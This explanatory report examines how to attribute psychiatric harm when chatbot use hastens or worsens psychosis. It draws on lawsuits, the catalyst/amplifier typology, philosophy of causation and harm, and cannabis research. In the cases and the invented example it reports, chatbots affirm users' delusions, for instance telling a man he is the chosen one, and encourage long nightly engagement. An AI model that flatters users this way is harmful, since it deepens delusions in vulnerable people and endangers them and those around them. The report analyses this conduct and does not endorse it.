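# Attributing harm when an AI system accelerates outcomes that might have happened anyway

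## What has to be decided when a chatbot is blamed for a crisis

Since 2024, families and former users have accused AI chatbot makers of driving people into psychosis, mania or suicide through weeks or months of conversation. The companies tend to answer that the person was already ill or at risk. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that brings such lawsuits, describes one of those who died as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told a court another teenager had, by his own account, shown risk factors for self-harm for years before he used its chatbot, ChatGPT.

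Someone who is already developing an illness can still fall ill sooner, or more severely, because of what a chatbot wrote to them. Proof that the person was vulnerable, or that the crisis followed the chats, is therefore not enough to establish whether the chatbot hastened or worsened the illness.

Researchers have begun to use the term AI-associated psychosis for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. It is not a recognised diagnosis. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) prefer it to the popular "AI psychosis" because it leaves open whether the AI caused the symptoms. In most of the cases they discuss, the person develops a false belief about a spiritual awakening, a conscious or godlike AI, or romantic love that the AI returns.

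### Illness, predisposition and trigger

Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality. A person in psychosis may have delusions (fixed beliefs that contrary evidence does not shift), hear or see things that are not there, or struggle to think coherently. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood, with very high energy, little need for sleep and often reckless decisions. It is the defining feature of bipolar disorder, and severe mania can include psychosis. Schizophrenia is a long-lasting illness whose main feature is psychosis.

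These states have no sharp boundaries. Nielsen and Osler (2026) point out in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that the main diagnostic manuals usually leave psychosis undefined, and they object to treating it as either present or absent. Delusions also shade into religious conviction, superstition and conspiracy thinking. When the onset of an illness can't be dated exactly, nobody can say exactly how much earlier it began than it would have without the chatbot.

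A predisposition is a lasting feature of a person, such as a family history of schizophrenia, that raises the chance of a crisis. A precipitating factor is an event or exposure that sets off a crisis at a particular time in someone at risk. Tom Pollak, a psychiatrist at King's College London, drew on both ideas in The Independent's *ChatGPT is fuelling psychosis, doctors warn*, saying that psychiatric disorders "rarely appear out of nowhere" but that chatbot use could be a precipitating factor.

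The standard way of combining vulnerability and stress is the stress-vulnerability model, which the psychologists Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring put forward for schizophrenia in 1977. The more vulnerable the person, the less stress it takes to bring on an episode. *The Vulnerability-Stress-Model* (Demke, 2022) collects their images for this, including a rope under a weight, where the rope's strength stands for the person's constitution and the weight for stress. If the rope snaps, it is more useful to ask whether it would have held without the last few kilos, and for how long, than whether it snapped because it was weak or because the load was heavy.

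Demke opposes the model, arguing that its mechanical images put the defect inside the individual and push poverty, abuse and other injuries out of view. Her criticism has some force here, because a defendant who emphasizes the user's vulnerability likewise locates the problem in the user rather than in what happened to them. But it does not refute the narrower claim that people differ in how much stress they can bear, which more recent reviewers still build on. Xenaki, Dimitrakopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Stress, Environment and Early Psychosis*, describe genetic risk, birth complications, childhood trauma and cannabis use as adding up over the years, until recent events push a person over a threshold.

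Fair evidence links recent life events to a first episode of psychosis. *Threatening Life Events and Difficulties and Psychotic Disorder*, a London study, compared 253 people who had a first episode of psychosis with 301 people from the general population. The odds of having lived through a threatening or intrusive event in the previous year were more than three times as high among the patients. The association grew with the number of threatening events, with an odds ratio of 2.7 for one event and 4.9 for two.

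An older study shows how such a comparison can mislead. The review *Life event stress and psychiatric illness* describes how Jacobs and Myers found in 1976 that 62 patients with first-episode schizophrenia reported 50% more life events than matched controls. The difference disappeared once they excluded events that the patients' own behaviour might have caused. A person who is becoming psychotic may quarrel, lose jobs and stop sleeping, which look like causes of the illness but may be its first effects. Nielsen and Osler raise the same doubt about heavy chatbot use, because people who are already vulnerable may be the ones who seek out the most intense exchanges.

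A chatbot could contribute to a crisis by confirming a false belief. Long hours of use may also do harm, even if every reply is sensible. A man who stays up until dawn talking to a chatbot for six weeks, for example, is in some danger whatever it tells him. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* names lost sleep and social withdrawal as stresses that chatbot use might add.

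### An invented case

In an invented case, a 23-year-old man whose brother has schizophrenia is sleeping badly. For six weeks he spends his nights talking to a chatbot whose replies affirm his belief that he is the chosen one, and then a hospital admits him with a first psychotic episode. OECD's *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026) summarizes a real suit in which a college student in Georgia makes broadly similar allegations, though there the belief was that he was a prophet.

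His brother's illness suggests a predisposition. The chats may be the precipitating factor. The bad sleep could be a stress in its own right or an early symptom of the illness.

Suppose that without the chats he had a 60% chance of developing the illness anyway, and that if he did, it would have started three years later, when he was 26. Both figures are assumptions, and the 60% is deliberately high, since most people with a brother who has schizophrenia never develop it. Fixing the numbers makes it possible to apply different methods to the same man and see where their results differ. Whether a doctor or a court could ever know such numbers about a real patient is a question for the later step of judging a single case.

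### What a chatbot could do to a crisis

Six effects are possible, and public argument usually considers only the two extremes, that the chatbot did everything or that it did nothing.

The crisis may be a *new case*, which would never have happened without the exposure, or a *hastened case*, which would have happened later anyway. Among 100 men exactly like the one above, all ill after six weeks of chats, 40 would be new cases and 60 would be hastened ones, though they would all look the same in the ward.

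Researchers studying stressful events and mental illness drew a similar distinction long before chatbots. Brown, Harris and Peto (1973), in *Life events and psychiatric disorders Part 2*, separated a "triggering" effect, where an event sets off an illness that would probably have come before long, from a "formative" effect, where the event either brings the onset forward substantially or produces the illness altogether. Using a statistical method they built for the purpose, they found a formative effect in depression and a triggering effect in schizophrenia. Their formative category includes both new cases and cases hastened by a long time. That grouping is reasonable, because an illness that arrives thirty years early harms a person nearly as much as one that would never have come, but it means that a formative effect does not by itself show that a case is new.

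In a *worsened case*, the crisis is already under way and the exposure makes it more severe or longer. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a possible example, in which a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and it drove him deeper into them.

The chatbot may also have *altered only the content* of a delusion. Nielsen and Osler use the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. Remembering, imagining and hallucinating a white mouse are different forms of experience with the same content. Delusions take their content from the world around the patient. One of the earliest detailed records of what looks like schizophrenia, from 1810, concerns a man who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. On this view, some people who now believe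 that a chatbot has chosen them would have had a similar delusion about the radio in another decade. But altered content can still do harm. A patient who believes that his mother is a spy is more dangerous to her than he would be if he believed that the moon was hollow, even if the underlying illness is the same.

The chatbot may also have had *no effect*. So many people use chatbots that some will fall ill during a period of heavy use by coincidence. Others will turn to chatbots more because they are falling ill.

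Finally, the system may have *averted or delayed* a crisis. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that researchers have suggested a calm, predictable AI assistant might draw a patient's attention away from threatening voices, and the commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* expresses hope that chatbots with proper safeguards could help with early intervention. Neither idea has much evidence yet. But a crisis that did not happen produces no patient, news story or lawsuit, so any count based on reported cases will miss this effect.

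### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor, object

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous published the best-known typology of these cases in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, explains it in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). A chatbot is a catalyst when it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness, an amplifier when it worsens existing symptoms, a coauthor when it encourages risky actions through a story it develops with the user, and the object when the delusion is about the chatbot itself. Torous's example of a coauthor is the chatbot that reinforced a young man's idea of himself as an assassin before he broke into Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the Queen.

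Torous thinks catalysts are very rare, and he would like clinicians to ask whether the AI was the catalyst instead of whether a case is "AI psychosis". His question is a clear improvement on the popular label, but it does not distinguish a new case from a hastened one, because his explanations give two different tests for a catalyst. The first is that the person had no history of psychotic illness, and the second is that the person was not likely to develop it.

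The chatbot was a catalyst for the invented man under the first test, because he had never had an episode, but not under the second, because he had a 60% chance of the illness anyway. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarises the catalyst role as the emergence of new symptoms in previously healthy people, which again depends only on his past. Someone who has had no episodes by the age of 23 could still fall ill at 26 or could never fall ill.

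| Possible effect | Without the chats | Nearest role in the typology |
|---|---|---|
| New case | No illness at any time | Catalyst |
| Hastened case | The illness, but later | Catalyst, if there was no earlier episode |
| Worsened case | A milder or shorter episode | Amplifier |
| Altered content only | The same illness with other delusions | Object, sometimes coauthor |
| No effect | The same illness, the same course | None |
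| Crisis averted or delayed | A crisis, or an earlier one | None |

The lower rows fit loosely because "coauthor" and "object" describe what passed between the user and the chatbot, not what would have happened without it. One chatbot could also fill several roles at once. If the invented man also thought the chatbot was a divine messenger, it would be both the object of his delusion and a possible catalyst. This is a minor problem for a clinician deciding what to ask a patient, but what would have happened without the chatbot is the central question for anyone deciding what harm to attribute to it.

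### Five questions

Even a firm answer about the system's effect would leave much unresolved, because the public argument mixes five questions: whether the system caused the crisis, how much harm it added, who must pay, who is to blame, and what should change for future users.

Suppose the man would have fallen ill in two weeks anyway, and the chats brought the illness on tonight. They caused tonight's breakdown in the ordinary sense, but they added only two weeks of illness. Or suppose the chats changed only the content of his delusions, and the new delusions led him to attack a neighbour. Then the system added a great deal of harm even though it did not cause the illness.

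Whether a company must pay is also a separate question from whether it deserves blame. In many countries a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. But if a company knowingly releases a system that affirms people's delusions, it has behaved badly even towards a user who would have fallen ill on the same day without it, and who therefore has no injury to claim for. Nielsen and Osler take a roughly similar position. They doubt that AI induces psychosis in any straightforward way, but they still want companies to answer for choices of tone, persona and memory made to keep people engaged.

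A user's vulnerability helps the company on the question of causation, because it makes it more likely that the crisis was coming anyway, but it can hurt the company on the question of blame if the company knew it had such users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said of users on the edge of a psychotic break that "we haven't yet figured out how a warning gets through", as The Independent reported. A remark like that is evidence of what the company could foresee, though not of what happened to any one user.

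The decision about what to change for future users depends least on solving the individual case. Au Yeung and colleagues want developers to test before release whether models reinforce delusions, and to monitor for harm afterwards, whether or not the condition ever becomes a diagnosis. An easy precaution can be worth taking on evidence too weak to win a lawsuit. Conversely, if a user found a coded message in a chatbot's soup recipe and this set off a crisis, the recipe would be a real cause, but developers would have nothing sensible to fix.

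On the stipulated figures, the invented man would have been well at 23 without the chats, whether his is a new case or a hastened one. Someone who counts only new cases as caused by the system will put the chance that it caused his illness at 40% and conclude that it probably did not. Someone who agrees on every fact about him but also counts hastened cases will put the chance at 100%.

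## Choosing what to compare with, and whether hastening counts as causing and harming

The person who puts the chance at 40% and the person who puts it at 100% agree on every fact but describe the outcome differently. Neither has said what the man would have been doing on those nights if he hadn't been talking to a chatbot. The description of the outcome and the assumption about what he would have done instead can each reverse the answer.

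### What to put in place of the chats

So far, "without the chats" has meant that he used no chatbot at all. Even that is vague, because a man who already sleeps badly might have spent the time asleep, awake in bed, or watching videos until four, and the 60% has to cover some mixture of these.

The philosopher David Lewis, who developed the theory that causes are what their effects depend on, writes in *Causation As Influence* that when we suppose an event did not happen, we imagine it removed completely from history, with nothing like it left behind. If we instead made the smallest change that removes the chats, nearly identical chats would take their place, perhaps one message shorter, and the man would have fallen ill on the same day. Removing the chats completely leaves a gap of six weeks, and what we should imagine in that gap depends on what we want to know.

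The table lists five candidates. The figures are again assumptions and describe 100 men exactly like him, all of whom fell ill in March at age 23.

| In place of the chats | What happens to the 100 men | Effect of the actual chats |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 60 fall ill at 26, 40 never do | 40 new cases, 60 hastened by three years |
| The same chatbot with safer replies | 20 fall ill in March anyway, 48 at 26, 32 never do | 32 new cases, 48 hastened by three years, 20 unaffected |
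| A rival chatbot that affirms just as much | All 100 fall ill in March | None |
| An online forum of fellow believers | All 100 fall ill in September | 100 hastened by six months |
| A friend who gets him to a doctor | 45 fall ill at 26, 55 never do | 55 new cases, 45 hastened by three years |

Whether a case counts as "new" or "hastened" depends on what the chatbot is compared with. The same man can be a new case compared with having no chatbot, but unaffected compared with using a rival chatbot.

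Comparing with no chatbot suits a researcher who wants to know whether using chatbots at all makes people like him ill. Comparing with safer replies suits an engineer, or anyone who says the product was badly designed, because it separates the effect of what the chatbot wrote from the effect of sitting up late with it. The 20 men who would have fallen ill in March even with safer replies are those for whom the lost sleep was enough. "Safer" needs to be defined, though, because a version that also ended the conversation at midnight might have spared some of them.

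The rival chatbot is the comparison that most favours the company. It does answer a real question, which is what would happen if a regulator took this one product off the market and left the others alone. For these men the answer is nothing, and that is a reason to regulate all such products together. It does not show that this chatbot left this man unharmed, any more than a poisoner is innocent because a second poisoner was waiting in the kitchen. (Whether being replaceable excuses anyone morally is a separate matter.)

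Comparing with the forum belongs in the wider argument about what chatbots add, given that people could already encourage each other's delusions. If the forum would have put him in hospital by September, chatbots as a technology hastened his hospitalization by six months.

If we compare the chatbot with a good friend, we attribute 55 new cases to it, instead of the 40 we get by comparing it with no chatbot. The extra 15 are men whom a good friend would have saved, but failing to save a man is different from making him ill. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* illustrates the mistake with a man who cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words. Otherwise he would have invited her to dinner, which would have cheered her up even more. If we compare the words with the dinner, we must conclude that the words harmed her, which is absurd. So a good friend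 is a reasonable model for what a chatbot might aim at, but a poor baseline for the damage it did.

Some philosophers take this variety to mean that there is no deep fact about harm. Alastair Norcross holds that whether an act counts as harmful depends on which alternative the context makes relevant. *Some Acts Really Harm* disputes this and defends a single standard comparison. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* takes a middle position, in which a situation raises a particular question and only some alternatives bear on it. That position fits the chatbot case best. People can choose which question to ask, but once they ask whether this product made this man ill, they can't choose just any comparison. From here on, this report compares what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot, unless it says otherwise.

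### How exactly to describe the outcome

The but-for test is the simplest test of causation and the usual starting point in court. Under this test, an exposure caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the exposure.

The test gives different results for the same 100 men depending on how the outcome is described. If the outcome is "he became psychotic", the chats pass the test in only 40 cases, because the other 60 men would have become psychotic anyway. If it is "he became psychotic in March", the chats pass in all 100, because none of the men would have become psychotic that month without them. The chats also pass in all 100 for "he was psychotic by his 25th birthday", but in only 40 for "he was psychotic by his 30th".

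It can be legitimate to include a date such as "in March" when saying what was caused, even if the date changes the verdict. Everyone dies, so if a cause of death had to be something without which the person would never have died, nothing would ever have caused a death. Lewis gives the example of Ned Kelly, the Australian outlaw who was hanged. Without the hangman he would have died sooner or later, but that would have been a different death, and the hanging caused the one he had.

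One way to build this into a theory is to treat an event's time as essential to the event's identity, as Lawrence Lombard argued in the 1980s. On his view, a psychosis that begins in March is a different event from one that begins three years later, so the chats caused the March psychosis in all 100 men.

Bennett (1987), in *Event-causation*, gave a counterexample to Lombard's view. Heavy rain falls in April. There are electrical storms in May and June, and in June lightning sets the forest on fire. Without the April rain, the forest would have been dry enough to burn in May, so the rain delayed the fire by a month. But if the June fire could not have happened at any other time, then it would never have happened without the rain, and the but-for test makes the rain a cause of it. Bennett thought that no theory should persuade anyone that the rain caused the fire.

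Yet we treat hastening differently. If lightning burns down a forest that would have burned a month later anyway, people say without hesitation that the lightning caused the fire. Bennett illustrates the difference with a stone on a wall. Suppose you know only that a movement of his affected when the stone fell, and you have to guess whether onlookers would say he caused the fall. That isn't enough information to base a guess on. You will guess yes if you then learn that his movement hastened the fall, and no if you learn that it delayed it.

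He thought this asymmetry was fatal to defining causation between events by what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a marriage counsellor brings one couple's reconciliation forward, and a misunderstanding delays another's. If the counsellor caused the first reconciliation, then the later one that couple would otherwise have had must count as a different event. If the misunderstanding did not cause the second, then the earlier one that couple would otherwise have had must count as the same event. But whether two possible reconciliations are the same event cannot depend on which one actually happens.

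Bennett himself suggested that to cause a fire is to bring it about that something burns "at a certain time rather than later or never". This is the most useful formula here because it mentions timing explicitly and covers both hastened outcomes and those that would otherwise never have happened. The chats made the man psychotic in March. Nobody knows whether he would otherwise have become psychotic at 26 or never, but the chats caused his psychosis in either case.

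In 1992, Penelope Mackie offered an explanation of the asymmetry based on the different ways hastening and delaying relate to prevention. Lewis, who refers to her, suggests that something that delays an event often does so by preventing an earlier version of it. People who have said that the rain prevented a fire are unwilling to add that it caused one, although it may have done both. Mackie leaned towards thinking that delayers are causes and that calling them causes is merely odd.

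The philosopher L. A. Paul proposed amending the but-for definition so that an effect depends on a cause if, without the cause, the effect would not have happened or would have happened later. This matches ordinary judgments about both the lightning and the rain. Lewis and Paul both came to prefer a symmetrical version, which replaces "later" with "at a different time".

The symmetrical version has an odd result for chatbots. Suppose a chatbot steadies a vulnerable woman, so that she falls ill at 28 instead of 26. On the symmetrical definition, the chatbot is a cause of her illness at 28. Lewis accepts such results, and counts the doctors who treated Kelly's wounds, so that he would live to hang, among the causes of his death. His verdict sounds perverse, but it creates no problem as long as nobody infers that the chatbot harmed the woman, since it gave her two more good years.

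The disagreement is almost entirely about whether delaying an event counts as causing it. All of these philosophers accept that bringing an event forward is normally a way of causing it. The argument that a chatbot did not cause a psychosis because the illness was coming anyway would also imply that Kelly's hangman did not cause a death.

### Whether everything becomes a cause of death

If changing the timing of an event is enough to cause it, a great many things count as causes. In the postscripts to *Causation*, Lewis (1986) imagines a victim, Boddie, who eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. A full stomach slows the poison, so the dinner slightly affects when and how he dies. It is hard to accept that the dinner was a cause of his death.

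The problem is worse with a firing squad. Eight soldiers shoot a man, and a ninth, who is gentle, does not. If each of the eight caused the death because seven bullets would have produced a slightly different one, then the gentle soldier also caused it by not shooting, because nine bullets would have produced a slightly different death too.

In the invented case, a neighbour's car alarm might have gone off on the last night, so that the man's first break with reality came at two in the morning instead of three. Was the alarm a cause of his psychosis?

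Lewis's earlier answer was that people have no settled view of how much an event can change before it becomes a different event. He called an event fragile to the extent that it could not have happened at another time or in another way. If a singer performs with laryngitis, we can say that she should have postponed the performance, or that she should have cancelled it and given another later, and mean the same thing. If you shoot a man on Tuesday whom another gunman would have shot on Wednesday, it may be impossible to say whether he would have died the same death a day later. Lewis thought our standards were vague, and that learning more about the shooting would not remove the vagueness.

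Lewis's later answer doesn't depend on the question. He proposed that one event influences another if a range of changes to whether, when and how the first happened would have produced a range of changes to whether, when and how the second happened. A chain of such influences then connects a cause to its effect. He compares this to finding out how a strange machine works by wiggling one part and seeing which others move.

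Influence comes in degrees. If the chatbot had been less flattering, or had talked to the man for one hour a night instead of six, his illness might have started months later or not at all. If the car alarm had gone off at another time, his illness would have started at a slightly different hour. Both influenced his illness, but the alarm's influence is so slight that we can ignore it in ordinary talk, just as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it.

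Critics have replied that the theory still counts too many things as causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, common sense may accept Boddie's dinner as a cause of his death being slow and painful, but not as a cause of his death. That seems to be how people talk, but the objection is less damaging than it looks. Saying that the alarm brought the breakdown forward by an hour fully describes what the alarm did, and it hardly matters whether we also call it a cause.

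Likewise, "The chatbot was a cause of his psychosis" is true whether the chatbot brought the illness forward by one night or he would otherwise have been well all his life. A headline or legal complaint that establishes only this has established very little. It also needs to show how much sooner the illness began, or how much worse it was, because of the chatbot.

### Preemption, and the NESS test

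Something can cause an outcome without making a large difference to it. This happens in cases of preemption, where one thing brings about an outcome before a backup can do so.

In the standard example, two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Suzy's throw obviously broke the bottle, but without it the bottle would have broken a moment later anyway. The but-for test therefore gives the wrong result, that her throw was not a cause, unless we define the effect as the bottle shattering at that exact moment.

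Suppose, likewise, that the invented man's flatmate subscribed to an equally flattering rival chatbot, and would have let him use it from the first evening if he hadn't already had one. With the rival, he would have fallen ill in the same week of March. The chatbot he used made no difference to whether he fell ill, and hardly any to when, but it still made him ill, because he never used the rival.

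Lewis's idea of influence gives the right result here. If the replies the man read had told him he was a hunted spy rather than the chosen one, his delusion would probably have changed too. Changing the replies that the rival would have written would not have affected him.

Hastening is a kind of preemption, with a longer gap between when the outcome happened and when it would have happened anyway. Something else, perhaps a bereavement or a bad winter, would have made 60 of the 100 men ill at 26, but the chats made them ill at 23.

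Legal theorists have proposed the NESS test for cases where the but-for test fails. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions, all actually present, that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that element. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) describes a case that shows why one might want such a test. X, Y and U shoot Z at the same moment. Any two of the shots would have killed him, but one alone would not even have injured him. If any one of the three had not fired, the other two shots would still have killed Z, so on the but-for test none of them killed him.

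Under the NESS test, all three shooters caused Z's death. X's and Y's shots together were enough to kill Z, but Y's shot alone would not have been, so X's shot was a necessary element of a sufficient set. The same reasoning applies to the other two.

In a case similar to the shots, three stresses fall on a vulnerable man in the same month: the nightly chats, the loss of his job and heavy cannabis use. Any two would have brought on his psychosis in March, but no single one would have, so he would have fallen ill in March even without the chats. The company could truthfully say that its product made no difference, and the cannabis dealer and the former employer could say the same of their own parts. The illness would then have no causes, a result the NESS test avoids.

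The NESS test needs careful handling in cases of preemption, however. Billy's throw, together with a bottle in its path, also looks like a sufficient set, and Lewis complains that simple theories of this type count the backup as a cause. The natural repair is to require that every condition in the set was actually met. For Billy's rock to break the bottle, the bottle had to be standing when the rock arrived, and it wasn't. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, argues that J. L. Mackie's theory, a close relative of the NESS test, handles preemption better than any competing theory, though he thinks it needs major changes for other reasons.

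The repair depends on knowing which process finished first. We can see whose rock hit the bottle, but when a man with a family history of schizophrenia falls ill after six weeks of chats, nobody can observe which process in his brain finished first. So the NESS test defines what would count as the chatbot causing his illness, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot did.

### Whether the chats harmed a man who would have fallen ill anyway

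Something can cause an event without harming the person affected, as the calm chatbot did when it delayed a woman's illness by two years. On the most widely held theory of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms you overall if you would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015) defends a version of this account in *Harm*.

Under this account, hastening an illness usually counts as harm. Without the chats, 60 of the 100 men would have had three more years of health, so the chats harmed them. But if falling ill at 23 happened to bring a man under the care of an excellent clinic, and his illness was milder for the rest of his life, the chats might have left him better off overall.

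The difficulty again comes from preemption. Jeff McMahan discusses people killed shortly before they would have died anyway, including a case set in the charge of the Light Brigade. If a soldier dies from one bullet when another would have killed him a moment later, he has lost only a moment of life, and the account implies that the fatal bullet hardly harmed him. Ben Bradley describes a similar case, in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. If the flatmate's rival chatbot was ready to take over, the account likewise implies that six weeks of affirmed delusions did the invented man no harm.

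In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem replies that such events are harmful in one respect but not overall. Life-saving surgery, for example, harms you by cutting you open, even though the operation as a whole benefits you. In Hanna's version of the reply, Batman's heart attack harms him in that it hurts and kills him, but it leaves him no worse off overall unless it was the more painful of the two deaths. This reply has some force, because if Batman knew that he was going to die within the minute, he would have little reason to care which of the two causes killed him.

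Bradley grants that much about Batman, but thinks the reply fails for an example of Norcross's. A violent man uses what he learned in anger management to stop himself from dismembering a philosopher, and chokes him instead. It seems wrong to count the choking as a benefit because the man is the kind of person who would otherwise have done something worse. A company could make the same argument by pointing out that it had been about to release an even more flattering model. Bradley eventually concluded that moral theory would do better without the notion of harm. That would be a serious loss, because the notion is hard to replace when someone has ended up in hospital.

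Neil Feit keeps the account and extends it to groups of events. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal, neither shooting alone made the victim worse off, but the two together did. On this view, the chatbot and the waiting rival would together have harmed the invented man.

Carlson and colleagues found a flaw in the way Feit defines such groups. A man with a headache takes two painkillers. Either pill alone would have cured him, but the two together also give him heartburn. He would have been better off skipping just one pill, whichever it was, so each pill harmed him, and on Feit's definition two harms together make a harm. But he would have been worse off skipping both, because he would still have the headache, so together the pills also benefited him. The same pair of pills can't both harm and benefit him overall. This objection defeats the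 definition, but not the idea that made it attractive, which is that a threat should still count as harmful even if another would have done the harm in its place.

Matthew Hanser defines harm without comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For him, to suffer harm is to undergo a certain kind of event, such as the loss of a good like sight. A man who loses his hold on reality has therefore suffered a harm, even if another chatbot would have had the same effect on him. His family will see it the same way, but this account gives no way to distinguish a loss of three years from a loss of fifty. Hanser also considers comparing what happened with a world in which neither the event nor anything relevantly similar took place. Hanna reports that Hanser doubts one can say what counts as similar without already assuming a theory of harm. That may be less of a problem for chatbots,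 because "any chatbot that affirms delusions" is a reasonably clear class of products.

Judith Jarvis Thomson once held that harming someone means leaving him worse off than he was before. Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015) notes that she had rejected this view by 2011, and *What it means for an event to harm* has since developed a new version of it. Comparing a victim with his own past is appealing because a doctor can examine that past, but not the life he would otherwise have led. But the comparison treats the hastened man and the new case alike, because both were well in January and ill in April. It also misses the harm to a patient who was about to recover when a chatbot kept him ill, since he is no worse off than before.

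Immerman proposes that you harm people if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing at all. On this view, the violent man harms the philosopher, and the kind words harm nobody. For a chatbot, "doing nothing" comes close to the first row of the table. Johansson and Risberg object in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that the proposal fails when someone does several things at once. This is a problem here because a chatbot company is always doing several things at once, such as answering, remembering earlier chats and sending notifications. Immerman's baseline therefore works better for the product as a whole than for any one of its features.

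A newer objection would apply even if there were no backup threats. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarizes an argument by Adam Wingårdh that, in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, raise the related worry that if physical processes involve chance, the life a person would otherwise have had could have gone in wildly different ways, so the value of losing it is indeterminate unless we may ignore the freakish possibilities. The invented man's 60% could therefore express our ignorance of a hidden fact about whether he would have fallen ill at 26, or there could be no such fact, only a chance. If there is only a chance, no evidence could ever show whether his was a new case or a hastened one. Either way,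 it is sensible to average over the possible outcomes, using the 60% as a weight.

### Counting time lost and added severity

The comparative account leads naturally to a measure of how much harm the chats did. Count the time by which the illness came early, count any extra severity, and weight both by how much they spoil a life:

harm = (*d* × *T*) + (*s* × *L*)

Here *T* is the number of years a person is ill when they would otherwise have been healthy, and *d* is the share of a good year lost to each year of illness. *L* is the number of years in which life is worse than the illness alone would have made it, and *s* is how much worse, also as a share of a good year. For a death, *d* is 1 and *T* is the years of life lost. If the exposure worsens an illness that had already begun, *T* is zero unless the exposure also prolongs the illness.

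Suppose the invented man's illness lasts from its onset until his death at 73 and takes away 0.4 of each year. Suppose also that falling ill at 23 kept him from getting his degree, which takes away another 0.05 of each of ten later years.

If he would have fallen ill at 26 anyway, he lost 0.4 × 3 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.7, good years because of the chats. If he would never have fallen ill, he lost 0.4 × 50 + 0.05 × 10, or 20.5. Weighting these by 60% and 40% gives an average of about 9.2. His actual loss was either 1.7 or 20.5 years (if there is a fact about it at all), but 9.2 is the fair figure for someone who cannot tell which.

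Almost nine tenths of that average comes from the 40% chance that he would have stayed well, even though his illness is more likely to have been hastened than newly caused. A company that shows that such a man would probably have fallen ill anyway therefore lowers the estimate of expected harm by much less than that finding seems to imply.

The result depends on how long the illness lasts. If it lasts five years whenever it begins, a man whose illness was hastened is ill from 23 to 28 instead of from 26 to 31. He loses three healthy years at the start and gets three back at the end, so *T* is zero and the only remaining harm is the lost degree, counted as 0.5. The harm of a new case falls to 2.5 and the average to 1.3. Someone might fairly object that the years from 23 to 26 matter more than the years from 28 to 31, because people train for work and find partners in those earlier years. That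 difference should be counted in *s*, with a reason for the number.

The choice of comparison matters even more. With the lifelong illness, the average loss is about 12 good years compared with the friend, 9.2 compared with no chatbot and 7.4 compared with safer replies. It is 0.2 compared with the forum, if those six months did no further damage, and zero compared with the rival. Of the 9.2 years, he lost 1.8 by sitting up all night with a chatbot, however sensible its replies, and 7.4 because this one told him he was the chosen one.

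## Telling new cases from hastened ones in populations: cannabis and psychosis

The figure of 9.2 lost years depends on the assumption that the man had a 60% chance of falling ill anyway. Nobody could measure that chance by examining him, because we can't observe what would otherwise have happened to him. Researchers can try to estimate such chances in populations by comparing people who had an exposure with similar people who did not, as they have done for cannabis since the 1980s.

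Cannabis is a useful model for chatbots because many people use it and very few of them become psychotic. *Association between cannabis use disorder and schizophrenia stronger in young males* (Hjorthøj, Compton and colleagues, 2023) cites United Nations figures showing that about 200 million people used cannabis in 2019. The lifetime risk of a psychotic disorder is about 7 in 1,000, as van der Steur, Batalla and Bossong (2020) note in *Factors Moderating the Association between Cannabis Use and Psychosis Risk*, and much of it depends on predisposition. Researchers have also argued for decades about whether cannabis causes psychosis or only reveals who was about to become psychotic anyway, and people now argue about nearly the same question with chatbots.

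### One cause among several

Many people who become psychotic have never used cannabis, and most people who use it never become psychotic, but neither fact shows that cannabis is harmless. Hall (2023), in *Minimizing policy-biased appraisals of the evidence on cannabis and psychosis*, thinks it more plausible that daily or near-daily use is a contributory cause, meaning that it combines with other factors to raise the risk of psychosis or brings the illness forward in people already at increased risk.

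In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed the standard way of picturing such combinations. His component-cause model draws each set of conditions that is enough to produce a disease as a pie, which he called a sufficient cause. Each slice is one condition, or component cause, and the disease begins when a pie is complete. Different pies can produce the same disease. The NESS test has the same structure, but Rothman was interested in populations.

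For the invented man, one pie might contain an inherited vulnerability, bad sleep, six weeks of chats and other, unknown conditions. The chats were the last slice. In 60 of the 100 men like him, another pie, with a bereavement or a bad winter in place of the chats, would have been complete at 26, while in the other 40 no other pie would ever have been complete. Whether a case is new or hastened therefore depends on whether another pie would have been completed later, and examining the one that was completed cannot show this.

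Under this model, a case of psychosis attributable to a person's genes can also be attributable to cannabis. If every case of a certain kind needs both an inherited vulnerability and cannabis, removing either would prevent all of them. All of these cases are therefore attributable to each cause, which is why the shares of a disease attributed to different causes can add up to far more than 100%.

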